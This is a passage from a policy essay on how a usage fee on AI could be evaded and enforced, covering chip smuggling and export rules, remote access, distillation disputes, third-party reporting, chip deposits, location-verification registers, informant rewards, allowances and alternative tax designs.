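Enforcement also changed. The arrests of March 2026 came between the announcement of the charge and the first shipments, and Epoch AI thinks the disruption of several large smuggling operations may reduce smuggling. A fall in smuggling in 2026 could therefore be due to the licences, the arrests or both.

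A cleaner test would be possible if China allowed H200 imports freely while the United States kept its charge. Smugglers would then compete with the legal price plus 25%. Any smuggled H200 sales to approved buyers would be a response to the charge, while sales to unapproved buyers and sales of Blackwell chips would still be a response to a ban.

### Renting banned chips in other countries

A Chinese company could use an advanced chip without importing it by renting one in a foreign data centre. American rules generally allowed this as long as the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not put the chip to a prohibited use, so Epoch AI leaves such use out of its smuggling estimate. It was avoidance rather than evasion, though it was off-ledger in the sense that no export record showed it.

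American politicians increasingly regarded remote access as a loophole. Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, listed "remote access workarounds" alongside smuggling (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Before the hearing, in November 2026, the government issued a rule to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around the export restrictions (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with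 an exception for many American-owned operators there.

The rule may reduce Chinese access to American chips, but it also removes a legal alternative to smuggling. A company that rented 1,000 chips in Malaysia must now find a provider with a licence, use weaker chips or break the law. In the earlier formula, losing the rental option raises *v*, the amount the company would pay for a smuggled server. A tax that covered self-hosting would similarly remove a legal way to avoid the tax, although the company could still pay it.

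### Copying models through their answers

Other disputes concern access to models rather than chips. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the output of another, usually stronger, model. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' output to build competing models.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November.

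The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because distillation can be standard practice and still break a contract if the original model's developer has forbidden it. Whether a particular company broke a contract depends on whose model it used and on what terms.

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither view provides an estimate of how many tokens the companies used, which a tax authority would want to know.

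The price of tokens is unlikely to be the main motive for unauthorised model access. If a developer collects 100 billion tokens of answers at $8 per million, it pays $800,000, and a 3% tax would add $24,000. That is a small amount for answers that might otherwise take years of research to match. A developer whose contract forbids the purchase has a stronger reason to hide it than avoiding the tax.

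### Resold and stolen access

People can also access a model through an unauthorised reseller or a stolen account. These two groups have different motives, and a per-token fee would affect them differently.

| Motive | Example | Likely effect of a fee |
|---|---|---|
| Regional ban | The developer doesn't sell in the user's country | Almost none, because the user can't buy legally |
| Contract terms | The user wants to train a competing model | Small, because the developer would refuse the sale |
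| Price | A reseller offers access below the official price | Makes the reseller's offer more attractive |
| Secrecy | The user doesn't want the developer to know who is asking | None, unless the tax requires more records |

Only the third motive resembles dumping a bag to avoid buying a sticker, and even then the fee may be a small part of the saving. Someone who uses $10,000 worth of tokens through a stolen account saves $10,000 without a tax and $10,300 with a 3% tax. The extra $300 would rarely persuade someone who wouldn't steal to save $10,000. A fixed charge could matter more for cheap models, because it can exceed the price of the tokens.

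Resellers can hide some of this use within recorded sales. If a reseller buys tokens openly and passes them on, the developer counts every token and can pay the tax on it, but its records show the reseller instead of the actual user. The government would lose revenue only if the tax rate depended on who the customer was, for example if researchers were exempt or if each country taxed its own residents.

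The tax could give users a stronger motive for secrecy if it revealed how they used a model. A hospital or law firm might not mind paying 3% more, but it might object if its provider had to report what it used the model for. If the tax authority needed only the total bill, such customers would have less reason to look for an unofficial supplier.

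## Enforcement and fee designs that reduce hidden AI use

Tax authorities find most of the wages that workers leave off their returns because employers report what they paid. Cloud companies could similarly report their customers' AI use, which would cover much of what a fee applies to, but not the use of firms that run models on their own servers. To reach those firms, a government could charge the fee when chips are sold, keep a register of who owns them, or make compliance cheap enough that few firms would hide their use.

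### The Danish audit experiment

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) measured tax evasion with and without third-party reporting, using a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest.

The audits found an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that an employer, bank or other third party had reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported, according to the working-paper version of *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* Third parties reported 95% of all income, so these figures imply that Danes evaded tax on about 2% of their income. About 87% of that evasion involved the 5% of income that third parties did not report.

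The next year, the authority sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit. The letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no clear effect on income that third parties reported, little of which had gone undeclared. Higher tax rates increased evasion only slightly.

The experiment randomised the audits and the letters but not the reporting, so part of the gap may exist because self-employed people are more willing to cheat than wage earners. The auditors may also have missed cash income that left no trace, which would make the true gap wider than the measured one.

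Suppose firms buy 80% of their tokens from providers that report their sales, and produce the other 20% on their own servers. At the Danish rates, 7.6% of all tokens would escape the fee, nearly all of them on firms' own servers. The rates for AI could be very different, since the Danish study covered individuals. Even so, an authority with good reports from providers would gain little from checking those reports more closely, and much more from finding self-hosted use.

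### What cloud companies could report or withhold

Firms that self-host often rent the hardware. The cloud company could report their chip use and bills to the tax authority each year, just as it could report a developer's training runs. Self-hosting would then go unreported only where a firm owned its chips.

The cloud company could also withhold the fee, adding it to each invoice and paying it to the government. Suppose a firm rents 1,000 chips all year at $2 an hour, which costs $17.5 million. A 3% fee comes to about $526,000. If the law exempts research and 40% of the firm's use is research, the firm can claim back $210,000. With withholding, the firm has to come forward and prove that it is owed a refund, so the authority no longer has to find the firm and prove that it owes the fee. Some firms would exaggerate their research, but the authority would at least know which returns to check.

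Withholding would be hard to impose on foreign cloud companies. A government could instead make business customers account for the fee themselves, as European firms already do for value-added tax on services they buy abroad. This relies on self-reporting, but the firm would still record the foreign invoice in its accounts to deduct it from its taxable profits.

American export rules already require sellers to look into who will use their chips, both when they sell H200s to China and when they supply foreign data centres. A defence bill before Congress would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to a former White House official cited in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

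These checks establish who a customer is and who owns it, but not how much computing it uses. They also apply to foreign customers, while most of a national fee would fall on domestic ones. A tax authority could still use the same method, because it needs to know which accounts belong to the same firm.

### A deposit on each chip

A charge on chips would cover servers that firms own. Only a few companies design the most advanced AI chips, so the authority would have far fewer taxpayers to monitor. A deposit on chips, with a refund for reported use, would follow the same theory as deposits on refrigerators. It is a version of the two-part instrument that Fullerton and Wolverton propose.

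Suppose a chip costs $30,000, lasts five years and could rent for $2 an hour. A fee of 3% of that rent would be $526 a year if the chip ran all the time. The government would also collect a $3,000 deposit when the manufacturer sells the chip, and return $600 for each year in which the owner reports its use.

| What the owner does | Total paid over five years, fee only | Total paid over five years, fee and deposit |
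|---|---|---|
| Reports the chip and all its use | $2,628 | $2,628 |
| Hides the chip | Nothing | $3,000 |
| Reports the chip but only half its use | $1,314 | $1,314 |

With the deposit, an owner who reports receives $600 per chip a year and pays $526, so reporting is better than hiding even if no inspector ever visits. The $74 difference has to cover the paperwork. That is easy for a firm with 1,000 chips, which would gain $74,000 a year, but a firm with a single eight-chip server would gain only $592.

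The last row shows a weakness of the deposit, which reveals that a chip exists but not how much it is used. The authority could assume that every chip runs constantly and lower the fee only for owners who prove otherwise. An owner whose records showed that its chips ran 60% of the time would pay $315 instead of $526. Owners would then be tempted to exaggerate idle time, but the authority could check their claims against their electricity bills.

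Deposits also tie up money. At 5% interest, the owner in the example loses about $450 over five years while waiting for refunds, which adds 17% to the cost of the fee.

A higher fee needs a higher deposit. A fee of 10% of the rent would be $1,752 a year and would need a deposit of at least $8,760, or 29% of the chip's price. At least one alleged smuggling operation sold chips in China at a markup of 28%, so a smuggler with similar costs could make a small profit by bringing in chips without the deposit. With a 3% fee, the deposit is only a tenth of the chip's price, and smuggling would have to be much cheaper to be profitable.

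Most governments would have to collect the deposit at the border, as the United States does with its tariff on H200s bound for China. The chips would often already be installed in servers. Google and Amazon also design chips for their own data centres, and where there is no sale, governments would have to charge the deposit when the chips entered the country or left the factory.

The law would also have to define an AI chip. If the deposit applied only above a certain speed, buyers could lawfully avoid it by buying more of the slower chips, much as Chinese companies ordered millions of weaker graphics cards that complied with the export rules. A deposit proportional to computing power would remove that advantage, but it would also apply to people who buy graphics cards for gaming, unless the government exempted small purchases.

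Owners of chips already in use have paid no deposit on them, so they lose nothing by hiding them. If the government paid refunds on these chips anyway, it would be paying out money it never collected. Japan solved this problem for cars by collecting the fee at compulsory inspections, which chips don't have. But the problem would shrink with time. If the total computing power in use doubled every year, chips from before the levy would make up no more than an eighth of it after three years. Firms might also rush to buy chips before the levy began, as Japanese households rushed to discard appliances in March 2001.

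**Resale.** If the refund goes to the registered owner, a used chip with two years left is worth $1,200 more with its record than without it. Buyers would insist on the record, which would give honest sellers a reason to report the sale. Exports are harder because a government that refunded the remaining deposit on exported chips would attract claims for chips that had never left the country, so it would need a way to check the chips' location.

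### Registers and location checks

Irwin and colleagues suggest a register of advanced chips for finding self-hosted models. The United States may soon take a step towards such a register, though to stop smuggling rather than to collect tax.

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The House's final version of the annual defence bill, released on 8 December, includes the act. Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

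The committee's version of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Companies would have to report failed checks and signs of tampering. An earlier version allowed only 180 days for both steps.

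Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists several mechanisms the department could choose from: facility inspections, statements by companies about where their chips are, and location signals from the chips themselves. Company statements are the weakest, since a smuggler would lie. Rehman objects that owners could move incriminating hardware before "periodic" inspections, and wants random visits instead.

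These rules would do little for an American tax authority, because they would not cover chips that stay in the United States. They might be more useful to other countries. The committee's version would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, and a foreign government could ask for the entries for chips in its territory. But the department would not have to keep this record, and might not share it.

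#### How a location check works

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the leading technical proposal. A server at a known location sends a signal to the chip. The chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay.

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. The check fails if the smuggler can copy the chip's identity to a device in Singapore.

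Satellite positioning would not work as well, because its signals don't reach far into data centres and are easy to fake.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, and recommends combining it with a central register. *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and says the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It favours a central ping system run by a trusted third party, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Inspectors would add to IAPS's software-only estimate. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) put federal spending under the Chip Security Act at about $12 million over the first several years.

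Even that is little compared with the value of the chips, but the checks would give a tax authority only part of what it needs. A chip that stops responding may have been smuggled, or it may be broken or switched off, and a response from the right building doesn't show whether the chip is running taxable work, exempt work or nothing. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes the checks as an early signal that helps investigators decide where to look, and that seems about right for a tax as well.

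#### Objections from industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia staff told him they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Foster and the association both have a stake in whether the bill passes, but CSET also considers location checks feasible.

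Nvidia publicly objects on security grounds, saying it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is campaigning for the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area. That answers the charge that the law would force Nvidia to build a kill switch, but hackers could still exploit whatever software the company added. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that tracking is not yet viable and could do more harm than good.

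Pings threaten privacy less than token audits do, since a ping gives only a rough location and doesn't expose the data on the chip. But competitors and foreign spies would still be interested in a central list of who owns how many chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive method, in which machines sold together regularly confirm that they are still near one another. The authority would learn that none had been taken away from the group, but not where the group was. That might be enough for a tax, as long as the owner had registered the whole group.

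#### Trackers and informants

American authorities also hide tracking devices in selected shipments they suspect are headed for China, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. The devices help build a case against a known suspect but would not find a firm that nobody suspected.

Rewarding informants might help expose hidden AI use. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Rewards could work better for AI fees than for rubbish fees, because a household can dump a bag alone, while a firm with secret servers needs engineers to run them and accountants to pay for them. If the firm's penalty were $1 million and the reward 20% of it, an engineer who reported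 the firm could receive $200,000, about a year's salary.

Nobody has measured how much rewards for reporting hidden AI use would raise the chance of detection. The rewards cost the government little because it pays them out of penalties, but it must also investigate reports that turn out to be false or malicious.

### Allowances and exemptions for small users

A government could spare small users the fee by giving everyone a free allowance or by exempting anyone below a threshold. Suppose the fee is $1 per million tokens and the allowance or threshold is 10 billion tokens a year.

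| Tokens used in a year | Fee if the first 10 billion are free for everyone | Fee if only users below 10 billion are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| 11 billion | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| 300 billion | $290,000 | $300,000 |
| 300 billion, split equally among 31 companies | Nothing | Nothing |

Under the exemption, a firm that uses 11 billion tokens can save $11,000 by hiding slightly more than a billion of them. Under the allowance, hiding the same tokens saves it only $1,000, so it has much less reason to cheat. The allowance costs the government $10,000 for every large user.

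Either design greatly reduces administrative costs. Suppose there are 100,000 users, the largest 2,000 account for 90% of the tokens, and registering and checking each user costs the authority $1,000 a year. If full coverage raised $500 million, $400 million would remain after these costs. Exempting the small users would raise $450 million and leave $448 million. An allowance would leave $428 million.

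An allowance has a more modest effect on hiding. It works like the prepaid first bag calculated for Charlottesville, but the firms with the most to gain from hiding AI use would use far more than the free amount. They could declare 10 billion tokens and hide the rest. The main advantage is that the authority would not have to search for models on laptops and in small offices, where checks would cost more than the fee and annoy many people.

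The most obvious way to abuse the allowance is to split a firm into several companies that each claim one. The usual remedy is to treat companies under common ownership as one taxpayer, and identity checks by cloud companies would help to link their accounts. The revenue threshold that Irwin and colleagues propose would need the same rule. The rule would not catch a firm that hired 31 independent contractors and had each use their own allowance. That might be lawful avoidance, and whether it was worthwhile would depend on the fee. In the example, the firm would save at most $300,000 and have to manage 31 contracts.

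### Cheap registration, amnesties and public compute

A firm may hide to escape the obligations that come with registering, even when the fee is small, as some miners in Kazakhstan may have done. A government that wants AI users to register could make registration free, ask only for the information it needs to calculate the fee, and pay for inspections out of general revenue.

A tax authority could also offer owners a benefit for registering their chips. The 2025 text of the Chip Security Act suggests that better detection of smuggling could let more partner countries receive "streamlined and larger shipments" of hardware, according to ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025). A tax authority might similarly speed up customs clearance for owners with registered chips. This would matter a lot to a company waiting for new servers, but little to one that already had all it needed.

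**Amnesties.** Some firms would miss the deadline to register and then stay hidden to avoid penalties. Suppose a firm has evaded $300,000 in fees a year for two years. If the surcharge equals the unpaid fees, the firm owes $1.2 million. An amnesty that waived the surcharge would reduce that to $600,000.

*Tax Evasion and Inequality* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman, 2017) used Scandinavian records to study what wealthy people did after a tax amnesty. Those who used the amnesty did not turn to more legal tax avoidance afterward, so the government did not lose the recovered revenue that way. This is encouraging, but these people had chosen to come forward, and firms may behave differently. A firm that declared its servers could still switch to exempt models or move its computing abroad.

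If firms expect amnesties to recur, they can hide now and pay the fee later without interest. An amnesty is therefore safest in the first year of a fee, when many owners have old chips without records and few have yet committed serious fraud. The government could charge interest on late fees and announce more inspections for the following year.

**Public compute.** Governments could give universities and small companies free or subsidised access to AI chips. This would give them a legal way to reduce what they pay in fees, much as free recycling does for households that pay per bag of rubbish.

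Renting 1,000 chips for a year at $2 per chip per hour costs $17.5 million, 33 times what a 3% fee on the same chips would raise. Few governments would spend that much just to prevent evasion, but one that already provided computing for research could exempt it from the fee at little extra cost. Hospitals and banks that self-host to protect their data would probably not use the free computing. Some users might resell their access, so the operator would need to know who was using the chips.

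### When the charge need not rise with use

If the government only wants revenue, it doesn't need to count tokens or FLOPs. Suppose every company with more than 1,000 AI chips pays a flat $100,000 a year. A company far above that threshold saves nothing by hiding some of its chips. The government only has to establish that the company is above the threshold, which is much easier than measuring how much computing it did. But the fee is about $100 a chip for a company just above 1,000 chips and $1 a chip for one with 100,000. Raising the fee in several steps for larger companies would be fairer, but would give companies near each step a reason to hide a few chips.

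A tax on profits also removes the reason to hide tokens. It adjusts to a company's ability to pay and uses accounts that the tax authority already examines. Irwin and colleagues think it carries a higher risk of discouraging innovation than a token tax. They cite research in which innovative firms moved to places with lower taxes, and argue that a tax on final consumption preserves the incentive to invest. An AI company that made no profit would also owe no profit tax, however many tokens it sold.

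Governments that prefer to tax consumption often have a value-added tax. It is a percentage of the sale, sellers already collect it, and most businesses can reclaim what they pay on their inputs. A bank that uses AI to sell taxable services therefore has little reason to hide its token use. But many financial services are exempt from value-added tax, and a bank that sells those can't reclaim all the tax on its inputs, so it would save some tax by self-hosting.

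None of these alternatives gives a company much reason to use AI less. Suppose a task costs a firm $1.00 in computing and is worth $1.02 to it, while pollution from the power plant costs other people 10 cents. A 25% profit tax takes half a cent of the firm's 2-cent gain, so the firm still runs the task. A flat fee doesn't affect the decision, since the firm owes it either way. A per-unit fee totaling 10 cents turns the gain into an 8-cent loss, so the firm no longer runs the task.

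The fee would work best if charged on whatever causes the harm. For pollution or pressure on the grid, a charge per kilowatt-hour is better than one per token, because two models can use very different amounts of power for the same number of tokens. The charge could also rise at hours when power is scarce. For data centres on the grid, the utility's meter already measures electricity use, so a firm could not lower its bill by misreporting its tokens.

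A government that wanted smaller training runs would have no such meter. It would have to charge for training compute, which requires counting FLOPs, and that count is hard to check when developers own their chips.
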